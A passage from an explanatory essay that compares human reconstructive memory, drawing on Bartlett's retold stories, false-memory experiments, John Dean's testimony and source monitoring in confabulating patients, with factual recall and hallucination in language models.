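# Can truthfulness be added to a system that reconstructs what it recalls? Human memory and language models

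## How people and language models recall facts

People recall an event or a fact by building it from partial traces and filling in the rest from general knowledge, which psychologists call reconstructive recall. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also build their answers, computing each word from patterns stored in their parameters during training. Unless someone gives them a search tool or a document, they can't look facts up. Both people and models can therefore state falsehoods fluently. Yet most of what people freely report is right, probably in part because they can often judge where a memory came from. The question is whether developers could train language models to do something similar, and whether that would make the models more truthful.

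The morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, first-year college students wrote down how they had heard the news, for a study by the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?* One student, R.T., wrote that she was in her religion class when some people walked in with the news. Two and a half years later, she remembered sitting in her dorm room with her roommate, seeing a news flash on television, running upstairs to a friend and then calling her parents. *Phantom flashbulbs* (2010), a chapter on the study, opens with both accounts. The New Yorker's *You Have No Idea What Happened* reports that R.T. was certain of the later one.

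Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report the invented model answer in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In May 2025, they also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title. R.T. was completely confident in one false story, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave a new date each time, which looks more like guessing than a false memory.

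### Bartlett's retold stories

The classic evidence for reconstructive recall comes from Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist who published *Remembering* in 1932. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, describes his procedure. Students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents read a Native American folk tale, "War of the Ghosts", twice at normal speed. They wrote it out from memory about fifteen minutes later, and again after longer and longer gaps, in one case after ten years. In the tale, two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe invite them to a battle. One of them goes, hears that he has been hit, feels nothing, and concludes that his companions are ghosts. At home he tells his story, and at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett chose the tale to see what educated English readers would do with a story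 that lacked the kind of order they expected.

Bartlett's participants mostly made the story more ordinary. Seal hunting became fishing, and by the second retelling over half of the participants had turned the canoes into boats. Place names changed and then disappeared. Participants either left out strange details or explained them, which Bartlett called rationalization. One participant decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and then found the whole story easier to follow.

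Bartlett (1932) printed one retelling, from 20 hours after the reading, in which the participant remembered details of the story but assigned them to the wrong characters. In the original, a young man says he has no arrows as an excuse for staying behind. In the retelling, the man who joins the party says this, and the ghosts have become the enemy. Wagoner describes a related error in which a participant's own interpretation of an odd detail often appeared first only in comments to the experimenter, then replaced the detail in later retellings. People had come to remember their interpretation as part of what they had read.

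Later psychologists questioned how much of this was memory. In 1967 Gauld and Stephenson suspected that participants were knowingly inventing material to fill gaps, and found few errors when they told people to write down only what they were sure of. But they tested recall immediately, and by Wagoner's account they counted only extreme departures from the text. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, tested people after 15 minutes, a week and six months. People forgot more over time, and a growing share of what they still reported was distorted. Strict instructions seemed to help on the first test, but Wagoner notes that the difference was gone a week later.

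fair evidence that the distortion lay in the memories and did not come only from loose reporting.

Reconstructed memories can still be accurate. Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that Bartlett gave several examples of impressively accurate recall and explained them with the same theory. One of his twenty participants still remembered the story's proper names after ten years. Rebuilding a memory can also correct it. Wagoner describes pairs of people who recalled the tale together and reached the original wording by disputing each other's suggestions.

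Reconstruction is also useful. In *Defending the narrative self*, Schechtman (2026) reviews evidence that remembering past events and imagining possible ones rely on overlapping brain mechanisms, and that condensed or updated memories often serve people better than exact ones would. But if one system produces both memories and imagined events, some other process has to distinguish between them.

### How a language model produces a fact

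Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that it predicts each next token better. In post-training, developers use examples and ratings to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions. Neither stage stores facts as entries in a table. Producing a fact from the weights alone is called parametric recall.

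Inside the model, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates. Attention components move information between tokens, while feed-forward components (MLPs) add information at a single token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how these parts complete a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple":

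1. Early layers enrich the subject. Their MLPs load the hidden state of the subject's last token with related material. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, this state pointed to words such as "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark".
2. Middle layers carry the subject's information to the end of the prompt, where the answer will appear. Information about the relation ("is owned by") gets there somewhat earlier. When the researchers blocked attention to the subject at this stage, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%.
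3. Late layers extract the attribute that fits the relation, usually through attention.

Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, completed correctly, and found this extraction pattern in about 70% of the predictions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to errors. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model can follow the three steps to "Honolulu". But Obama's name also appears very often near "Chicago", so the same steps can lead to that false answer.

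The three steps are best taken as an outline, because newer work suggests that more than one path through a model's layers can produce the same fact, and that the components involved differ between model families. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to give the right answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed the other layers internal states from the same sentence about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". Across 2,000 prompts per model, the paths through these layers averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and many skipped layers. A second, deeper path also worked in about four out of five cases, though it is unclear whether the models use it without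 intervention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the subject's last token.

Models fill gaps in recall with general knowledge, much as Bartlett's readers did. This is better evidence that their recall is reconstructive than scattered storage is, because a hard disk can scatter a file over many sectors and still return it exactly. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda identified attention heads that respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. These heads promote many answers of the right type, whoever the question is about, although the effect may be weaker in larger models. A mechanism like this would explain why a model that lacks someone's birthday still produces a well-formed date. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar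 pattern in models' recall of scholarly references. Recall improved along an S-shaped curve with model size and the amount of training text on the topic, and at the bottom of the curve the models fabricated references from templates.

Reading from text in the conversation is different from recalling a fact. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes information stored in a model's parameters from information present only while it runs. If a user pastes in Kalai's CV and asks for his dissertation title, the model can copy the title from the CV, and the user can check the answer there. Models also make mistakes when reading from text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3.

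### Honesty, accuracy and related terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of the statements made that are true | A witness answers ten questions and gets nine right: 90% |
| Quantity | The share of all the facts asked about that the speaker correctly reports | The lawyer had asked twenty questions, so those nine make 45% |
| Abstention | Declining to answer | The witness says "I don't know" to the other ten |
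| Honesty | Saying what one takes to be true and not misrepresenting how sure one is | "I think it was Tuesday, but I could be wrong", from someone who thinks exactly that |
| Truthfulness | Reliably asserting what is true and not asserting what is false, which takes both honesty and accuracy | A pharmacist knows the usual doses and admits it when she doesn't know one |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right | It rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance |
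| Discrimination | The ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones | A student feels sure of the answers she got right and doubts the others |
| Confabulation | Producing false content sincerely, as if remembered, with no intent to deceive | R.T.'s dorm room |
| Hallucination | A language model's fluent but false or unsupported statement | Kalai's three birthdays |
| Source monitoring | Judging where a remembered item came from | Remembering that a rumour came from a neighbour and not from the newspaper |
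| Reality monitoring | Separating what one perceived from what one imagined or produced oneself | Working out whether you locked the door or only meant to |
| Probe | A simple classifier that learns to read a property off hidden states | A classifier that predicts from hidden states whether an answer is correct |
| AUROC | The chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | At 0.8, a detector of false answers ranks the false one higher in eight pairs out of ten |

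Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

Honesty is also different from accuracy. R.T. was sincere but wrong. A liar can also say something true. A man who wants to mislead the police might believe his friend is at the library and tell them the friend is at the railway station. If the friend happens to be at the station, the man has lied even though his statement is true. Checking statements against the facts therefore measures accuracy, but it reveals little about honesty unless one also knows what the speaker believed.

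Kalai and colleagues compare a model's made-up answers to a student's bluffs in an exam, which are plausible answers the student has little confidence in. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, prefer the term "confabulation", but stress that models lack awareness and that the comparison with people is a metaphor. The two readings suggest different remedies, because a bluffer already has some signal of not knowing and needs a reason to act on it, while a confabulator may have no such signal.

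### Where the comparison breaks

R.T.'s error concerned an event she had lived through. Psychologists since Endel Tulving have distinguished memory of such events, called episodic memory, from semantic memory, which holds general facts. Radulovic, Lee and Ortony (2018), in *State-Dependent Memory*, describe episodic memories as combining the place, time and sensory detail of an experience. When a model names Obama's birthplace, it is doing something closer to semantic recall. People, like models, are often poor at naming the sources of such facts, and few could say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France. It is therefore often fairer to compare a model to a person answering general knowledge questions, and findings about episodic memory may not apply to it.

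People can also use the sensory detail of a remembered episode to judge where the memory came from. A language model's training text usually has no label of origin beyond what the text itself mentions, and medical papers and novels adjust the same weights. Berberette and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 7B to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to cite a source for the description. It named and summarized a paper that does not exist. The model had not consulted any paper when it wrote the description.

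Recalling something changes what people recall later. In Bartlett's experiments, the first retelling largely set the form of later ones. Language models have an advantage here because answering a question does not change their weights. A model's earlier answers influence later ones only if they remain in the conversation or if developers use them in further training.

Three views of where truthfulness comes from lead to different plans for improving models. In the first, recall produces both true and false candidates, and a monitor catches the false ones by checking where they came from. In the second, truthfulness depends mainly on the speaker's choice of what to report, how much detail to give, and when to say "I don't know". In the third, it depends mostly on recall itself, so learning and retrieving facts better helps more than any later check.

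## How accurate human memory is

Psychologists can get ordinary people to remember words that nobody showed them and even crimes they never committed. Yet when people simply describe something that happened to them, more than 90% of the details that can be checked are correct. These results are compatible, since the difference comes mostly from how the experimenters chose the material and asked the questions.

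### Experiments that produce false memories

The simplest method uses a list of words. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) gave people lists of 12 words. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", all associated with the word "sleep", which was not on the list. When people tried to recall a list immediately afterwards, they produced the missing word 40% of the time. The experiment followed a 1959 study by James Deese. Psychologists now call the procedure the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) paradigm and the missing word the critical lure.

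People recall the lure, a related word that was not on the list, about as often as they recall words from the middle of the list, even when experimenters urge them not to guess, according to a review by Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011). After a delay, they often recall the lure more than the real words, because they forget the real words but keep producing the lure. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists built to produce this illusion and found large differences in how well they worked.

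Other experiments introduce the error after the event. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* describes one in which 150 people watched a film of a car accident. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the word "smashed", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to say yes. Some later experimenters supplied false information more directly. In *Shared memories of event details in the human brain*, participants looked at images of eight events and then read narratives containing errors, which the researchers attributed to another eyewitness. Nobody warned them that the narratives might differ from the images.

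With enough effort, experimenters can plant a memory of a whole event. The Association for Psychological Science's *Past Imperfect* describes two examples. In 2002 Kimberley Wade and colleagues used fake photographs and guided imagery to convince 10 of 20 people that they had ridden in a hot air balloon as children. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter interviewed 60 people three times, pressed them to remember, and cited false evidence supposedly from a parent or other caregiver. By the end, 70% reported believing they had committed a serious theft or an assault in early adolescence.

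These experiments show that people can sincerely remember things that did not happen. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in everyday life, because the experimenters chose the material and the questions to cause errors.

### John Dean and the White House tapes

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely have a record to check a memory against. One exception is the testimony of John Dean, former counsel to President Richard Nixon. In June 1973 Dean told a Senate committee how the White House had tried to hide its part in a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. His 245-page statement described dozens of meetings, and some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had been secretly taping conversations in the Oval Office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two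 meetings.

The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, just after a grand jury had indicted seven people, none of them senior officials. Nine months later, Dean testified that Nixon had asked him to sit down, praised his work, and said he was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean also remembered warning Nixon that the cover-up might unravel. The transcript of the opening conversation contains none of this, and later in the meeting Dean predicted the opposite, that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon eventually complimented him for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean left this phrase out of his testimony. Neisser thought Dean was describing the meeting as he wished it had gone.

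Dean did better on the meeting of 21 March 1973, when he told Nixon that there was "a cancer" close to the presidency. He remembered the gist of the first hour well, but he had prepared his part in advance as a report and did most of the talking. He forgot almost everything that happened after Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, joined them. Nixon said repeatedly that day that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars for their silence. Dean remembered the remark, and even Nixon rolling back his chair to make it, but he placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, whose transcript does not contain it.

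Neisser concluded that Dean was often wrong about particular conversations but right about the situation behind them. There was a cover-up, which Nixon knew about and was willing to pay for. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like these, which seem to be of a single event but draw on what many events had in common.

I would not put much weight on Dean's being right about the cover-up as evidence about his memory for conversations.

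Dean had worked on the cover-up for months and would have known about it even if he had forgotten every meeting. Neisser also guessed that reconstruction played a larger part than usual in Dean's testimony, because Dean was ambitious and the stakes were high.

### Memory for staged events

To find out how often people make mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them, researchers need realistic events whose details they already know. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, used two such events at Baycrest, a hospital in Ontario. One was a 30-minute audio-guided tour of art and other objects on display. Forty people took the tour, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Past Events Retain Remarkable Fidelity as We Age* reports that they described it two days later. The other was a respiratory mask fitting that the hospital required of its staff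 during the 2003 SARS outbreak. It followed a script, so the researchers knew what had happened. They asked 34 employees to describe it between one month and three years afterwards.

The interviewers used only general prompts, such as "Is there anything else you can tell me about this event?" The researchers then split each account into single details, including actions, sights, places and times, and checked all the verifiable ones. The average share of correct details ranged from 93%, for older people who had taken the tour, to 95%. The Association for Psychological Science reports that no participant scored below 70%.

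But people had forgotten most of what happened, recalling at best about a quarter of the experience. Tour participants aged 19 to 35 gave an average of 79 details, and those aged 65 to 75 gave 52. Employees gave an average of 23 details about the mask fitting. These amounts may not apply to other events. *Minimal memory for details in real life events* notes that estimates of how much people retain vary widely with the design of the test.

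Diamond (2021), in *How accurate is our memory?*, reports that 76% of participants still made at least one error. This is unsurprising even at such high accuracy, because if 94% of the details in an account are right, an account with 50 checkable details contains three mistakes. After reading a description of the study, about 400 academics, including memory researchers, guessed that accuracy would be much lower, with at best around 40% of the details correct.

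Diamond stresses that these results apply to "clean" conditions, without misinformation, leading questions or other events that people could easily confuse with the one they were recalling. The mask fitting was also a routine procedure. Employees who knew how fittings usually go could have filled in some details correctly without remembering them, which may have raised the accuracy figure.

### Why the two sets of results agree

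The usual way of reporting word-list experiments makes recall seem much less accurate than it is. Across 108 published DRM studies, Koriat and colleagues found that people recalled the lure 34% of the time and any given word from the list 50% of the time. Comparing these two rates directly overstates the share of reported words that are false, at about two in five, because each list has only one lure and often about fifteen real words. Someone who recalls half of a 15-word list reports, on average, 7.5 real words, about a third of a lure, and slightly less than a third of another wrong word, so about 92% of the reported words are right.

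Koriat and colleagues calculated this share for each of the 108 studies, and the average was 89%. It was over 93% when young adults who had deliberately studied the lists recalled them immediately. In the terms used earlier, 50% is the quantity of recall and 89% is its accuracy. The distinction is easy to miss. The researchers surveyed 38 psychology students who had just read and discussed a review of DRM research, and 84% said that a recalled word was about as likely to be a lure as a word from the list.

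In Shaw and Porter's study, 70% of people accepted a planted memory of one invented crime after repeated suggestion. That figure does not measure what share of those people's other memories were false.

Reconstruction can produce both the errors and the high accuracy. The experimenter deliberately leaves "needle" out of a list containing "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sew", where it would easily fit. Bartlett likewise chose a story that would not fit his readers' expectations. In everyday life, expected details are more often true, so filling a gap from general knowledge often gives the right answer. Invention can also be very rare. In *The Difference between Right and Wrong*, a study in which younger and older adults retold fictional stories, only 0.01% of the details were fabricated, too few to analyse.

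Reconstruction therefore doesn't in itself make memory unreliable. But people fill gaps most accurately when the missing details are typical and least accurately when they are unusual, so memory that is accurate on average can still be wrong about an unusual detail that a court needs to know.

### Confidence and consistency

Since listeners usually can't check a memory against a record, they often judge it by how sure the speaker seems. R.T. and Dean were both confident about things that had not happened. Even so, Wixted, Mickes and Fisher (2018), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, argue that highly confident eyewitness reports are usually accurate if nothing has contaminated the memory and the interviewer uses suitable methods. Their evidence comes from many mock-crime experiments and a few field studies. Wade, Nash and Lindsay (2018), in *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability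 of Eyewitness Memory*, agree with the main argument but see a risk of overstating witnesses' reliability that is comparable to the risk of understating it.

A witness's confidence at the first interview matters more than confidence at trial because the witness's memory may be contaminated by the time of the trial. The witness may have heard other accounts and repeated their own many times. Questioning can also lead people to claim more than they remember. When Senator Howard Baker asked Dean whether Nixon had said that nobody in the White House had been indicted, Dean first admitted that he couldn't recall it. Under further pressure, he claimed to remember something close to Nixon's exact words on another point. A few minutes later, he insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript.

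Inconsistent recall is another possible sign of error. In *That's not what you said the first time*, Stanley and Benjamin (2016) showed 77 students 60 pictures of simple objects, then asked them to list the objects on several tests a few minutes apart. Items that students listed on both of the first two tests were right 91% of the time. Items that they listed on only one were right about 73% of the time, with little difference between those dropped and those added on the second test. In a second experiment, the figures were 87% for consistent items and 63% to 69% for the others.

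Stanley and Benjamin explain this by changes in the cues available to people from one attempt to the next. Many different cues can bring back a strong memory, but only some can bring back a weak one. People whose lists varied more were also less accurate on the items they repeated. The procedure may have encouraged guessing, though, because students faced 60 blanks and could not move on until five minutes had passed.

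Witnesses to more realistic events also change their accounts, often without being wrong. Stanley and Benjamin describe an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people watched a video of a mock crime and were interviewed about it twice. In the second interview, 98% added at least two new details. The added details were less accurate than the repeated ones, but both were highly accurate. Lawyers who treat any late addition as a sign of an unreliable witness therefore go too far.

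A contradiction is stronger evidence of error than an addition or an omission. R.T.'s two accounts, for example, could not both be true.

### When memory is mostly reliable

*Regaining Consensus on the Reliability of Memory* (Brewin, Andrews and Mickes, 2020) argues that psychologists have come to overstate how unreliable memory is. It disputes three common claims: that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy, that experimenters can easily implant false childhood memories, and that the public wrongly thinks memory works like a video camera. It concludes that memory is malleable but "not unreliable under normal circumstances", provided that nobody contaminates it or subjects the person to prolonged suggestion.

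Researchers disagree most about how easily suggestion creates false memories. In an earlier review, Brewin and Andrews proposed that at most 15% of people are susceptible to false childhood memories. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the figure is higher and that a few short, low-pressure interviews can be enough to create one. They added that even 15% would be a serious problem. Otgaar, Howe and Patihis (2022), in *What Science Tells Us About False and Repressed Memories*, put the figure at about 30% of people tested.

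Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a memory. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin reanalysed transcripts from an Irish replication of an experiment in which Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to plant a childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall. The replication's investigators had counted many more false memories than the participants reported. Participants they counted as having a false memory explicitly recalled, on average, fewer than two of six suggested details. Of those they classed as having a full false memory, 20% did not recall being lost. People can accept that an event probably happened without remembering it, although either could mislead a court.

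Delay alone seems to reduce how much people recall more than how accurately they recall it. Diamond and colleagues found that people still recalled the mask fitting accurately years later. In Bergman and Roediger's study, by contrast, recall of Bartlett's story became less accurate with time, perhaps because the story was so strange. R.T. could have formed a false memory from later news coverage and conversations, whereas employees probably heard little about the mask fitting afterwards.

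Accuracy also depends on the kind of detail, and people often have trouble remembering when and where something happened. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that older adults in a companion study by Diamond and Levine were less likely than younger ones to remember the true order of events. *Past Imperfect* describes an experiment in which 51 adults used a GPS tracking app and, a week later, chose where they had been from four options. They were wrong 36% of the time, compared with the 75% expected from guessing.

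The same article reports a survey of 6,313 people in which nearly 40% dated their earliest memory to age two or younger, although memories from that age are highly improbable. Shazia Akhtar and colleagues, who ran the survey, suggest that some of these memories came from later experiences, photographs or family stories. Like Dean with Nixon's million dollars, these people may have remembered something real but been wrong about where it came from.

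## The view that a monitor can check what recall produces

Early in her career, the psychologist Marcia Johnson helped show how readily people add to what they hear. She and John Bransford gave people short stories, including one about a spy who throws a secret document into a fireplace just in time. Listeners often later claimed they had heard that the spy burned the document, but the story didn't say so, and he might have been hiding it in a cold fireplace. In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson recalls that something about this picture of the mind bothered her. If people construct so much of what they remember, she asked, "What keeps us from careening into a dysfunctional land of fabrication?"

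Marcia Johnson, working with Carol Raye and others, proposed that people check whether what they recall came from the world or from their own thoughts. If this is right, a better monitor could make a system that invents things more truthful, even if its recall stayed the same.

### How people judge where a memory came from

Johnson and Raye published their model of reality monitoring in 1981. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended it to sources of every kind, such as two speakers or two newspapers, calling it the source monitoring framework. Johnson and Mitchell, in *Source Monitoring*, explain that in this framework people infer a memory's origin from its contents, because the memory usually has no label that specifies where it came from.

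A memory may contain perceptual detail, such as colours and voices, and context, such as place and time. It may also contain emotions and traces of mental effort, such as the work of forming an image. Memories of real events usually have more perceptual and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events have more traces of effort. People also use such differences for finer judgments. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that it was on the radio.

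Johnson and Mitchell give the example of a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party. With a few details added, the framework would treat it like this:

1. The memory comes with features. You can picture both men, hear Frank's voice and place them by the kitchen door, and you have no sense of having made any of it up.
2. You make a quick judgment. Memories with this much detail are usually of things you saw, so you accept this one, probably without noticing that you have decided anything.
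3. You may then check it against other knowledge. You remember that Frank was out of town that weekend, so however vivid the memory is, something must be wrong with it. Perhaps you saw them together at another party.
4. How far you go depends on what a mistake would cost. In a chat about the party you would probably stop at the quick judgment. If a detective asked whether Frank was there, you would want more evidence before saying yes.

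The same steps also produce errors. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so people making the quick judgment sometimes mistake a dream for a real event. People's beliefs about their own memory can also mislead them. Someone who assumes that they would always remember thinking of an idea themselves will tend to credit it to another person when they recall no effort in producing it. Johnson and Raye called this the "it had to be you" effect.

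Garrison and colleagues tested how much the features matter. They gave 45 people familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word so that people had to supply it. Later they presented the first word and asked whether its partner had been perceived, imagined or new. People were worse at judging the source when they had heard the pairs than when they had read them, as the researchers had predicted, because a word said silently resembles a heard word more than a printed one. Saying the pairs aloud at the start improved the later judgments. When people confused the two sources, they were more likely to take an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse, so human monitoring seems biased towards accepting what the mind generates as real.

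People can still tell their own ideas from other people's more easily than they can make some other source judgments. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, found that people could tell words they had produced from words they had heard more easily than they could tell two outside sources apart. Words heard from different speakers leave similar traces in memory, and only the words people produce themselves also leave a trace of having thought of them.

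*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) places this kind of checking at the end of a longer sequence. When something happens, the brain has to bind its features together and keep them separate from those of similar events. To recall it, a person forms a description of what they are looking for, which reactivates part of the stored pattern, and the rest of the pattern then fills in. The person then has to decide whether the result is a memory rather than a fantasy or a stray thought, and then whether it belongs to the event in question. John Dean got the second decision wrong when he assigned Nixon's remark about a million dollars to the wrong meeting.

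The monitor therefore depends on earlier steps. If someone never stored the time and place together with a remark, careful checking cannot bring them back.

### Evidence that checking is separate from recall

Some of the best evidence comes from patients who confabulate after brain damage. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of such patients, notes that clinicians sometimes call confabulation "honest lying".

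The review describes patients who confidently recount events that never happened. Some act on these false memories, for example by setting off to catch a train to a job they held when they were young. The review links the symptom to damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. According to *Frontal Lobes and Episodic Memory*, most researchers now agree that frontal damage disrupts how people search for memories and check what comes back, but spares the storage of new ones.

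Schacter and colleagues describe a patient whose alcohol-induced Korsakoff's syndrome caused severe amnesia and who at first also confabulated. A scan showed low blood flow in the lower frontal lobes and in a deep region that memory depends on. Four months later, the confabulation had disappeared and blood flow in the frontal region had returned to normal, but the amnesia remained and flow in the deep region was still low. One would expect this pattern if the patient had regained a monitor without regaining the memories, though this is only one case.

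Another patient, B.G., had damage confined to part of the right frontal lobe. B.G. was extremely prone to "recognizing" things that experimenters had not shown, but did not produce an abnormal number of false items in free recall. In studies of patients with a burst aneurysm near the frontal lobes, lasting confabulation appeared only in those who had both ventromedial frontal damage and amnesia from damage to the nearby basal forebrain. Schacter and colleagues conclude that poor monitoring alone doesn't explain confabulation, because something must also bring the wrong information to mind. A monitor therefore matters most when recall produces many false candidates.

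Researchers disagree about when the check happens. One group, led by Armin Schnider, argues that a filter suppresses memories irrelevant to the present before people become aware of them. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that patients who acted on their confabulations did no worse on tests of executive function (planning and mental control) than equally amnesic patients who did not confabulate. This is evidence against the idea that a general failure of slow, deliberate checking causes their confabulation. If the filter works early, a check added after recall might not have the same effect.

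These patients also don't fill every gap. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites several studies in which they answered "I don't know" to questions nobody would be expected to answer, such as what they did on 13 March 1985. One exception is C, a Korsakoff patient described in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, who confabulated unusually often in reply to such questions about his own past.

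Patients who confabulate about general knowledge are the most useful comparison with language models. *Strategic retrieval and the frontal lobes* compared confabulating patients with other amnesic patients whose memory loss was just as severe. The confabulators were worse at recalling both historical knowledge and personal memories in response to cue words. Prompting them produced more confabulations but also more true memories. The study attributes this pattern to damage to processes that guide the search and monitor its results in both kinds of memory. C, however, confabulated about his own life but not unusually often about general knowledge, while an earlier patient, A.B., confabulated about both. People probably monitor their recall of general knowledge, but perhaps not with exactly the same process they use for personal memories.

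Other evidence comes from people who hear voices. *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations* describes a typical test of reality monitoring. Patients hear eight words and imagine hearing eight others, then see all sixteen mixed with eight new ones and identify each as heard, imagined or new. Garrison and colleagues report that people with schizophrenia tend to do badly on reality monitoring even when they recognize old items normally. They also cite a meta-analysis that linked hallucinations to a tendency to attribute one's own thoughts to an outside source. The link doesn't establish which causes which, and it provides little evidence about language models, whose "hallucinations" share the name but involve no false perception.

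Healthy people show a similar separation. When experimenters demand a very fast answer, people can recognize an item before they can tell whether they saw or imagined it. Johnson and Mitchell report that children have more trouble than young adults telling sources apart, especially similar ones, perhaps because the frontal lobes mature late. Memory for sources declines more in old age than memory for items, according to *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*.

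Together, these findings are good evidence that people can lose much of their ability to check memories while keeping much of their ability to produce them. They are weaker evidence that a single monitor does all the checking.

### Whether people can learn to monitor better

Asking people where a memory came from is sometimes enough to prevent an error. Schacter and colleagues describe an experiment by Dodson and Johnson in which students had seen pictures of some objects and only read about others. Students were less likely to claim that they had seen an object they had read about when they had to say where each item came from than when they had to choose which item they had seen. They evidently had information about the source that they did not always use.

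Closer scrutiny often fails on the word lists that produce false memories. Two research teams asked people to look for specific details in their memory of each word they recognized. People remembered slightly more about how the listed words had sounded, but they could not use this difference to reject the theme word missing from the list. Scrutiny helped only in one experiment that mixed the lists together. Even after studying and recalling the same lists five times, people still produced more than 30% of the missing theme words.

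Changing what people store works better. When Israel and Schacter showed a distinctive drawing with each word, people made far fewer false recognitions. In 2001 David Gallo, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott found that warning people about the illusion before they studied the lists reduced errors, while warning them just before the test made almost no difference. An early warning gives people a chance to spot the missing word and remember that it was missing. Late warnings can still help with other errors. In a 2014 meta-analysis of experiments that gave witnesses misinformation, Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay found that telling witnesses afterwards about the misinformation cut its effect by more than half.

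Training has helped some children. In 2002 Karen Thierry and Melanie Spence taught three- and four-year-olds to tell what they had seen live from what they had seen on video. The trained children then answered misleading questions more accurately than untrained ones. In the same year, Debra Poole and Stephen Lindsay had children watch science demonstrations and later hear their parents read a story describing some events that never happened. Practice in telling the two sources apart reduced false reports among seven- and eight-year-olds, but not among younger children.

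Adults with schizophrenia can also get better at identifying the source of a memory. In a small 2012 trial, Karuna Subramaniam and colleagues gave patients about 80 hours of computer exercises in hearing, vision and social understanding, while other patients played computer games. Those who did the exercises became better at telling words they had made up from words the experimenter had supplied. The exercises did not train this skill directly, so the patients may have improved because they perceived and stored the words more clearly, not because they checked the source more strictly.

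The largest reported effect comes from confabulating patients. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017), Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues treated ten patients over nine sessions and compared them with ten on a waiting list. In each session, patients learned twelve items, such as pictures, news stories and photographs of their own lives, then recalled them and said where each had come from. The therapist pointed out every error, showed the original item again, and told patients that not answering was better than guessing.

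| Average score | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting list, before | Waiting list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
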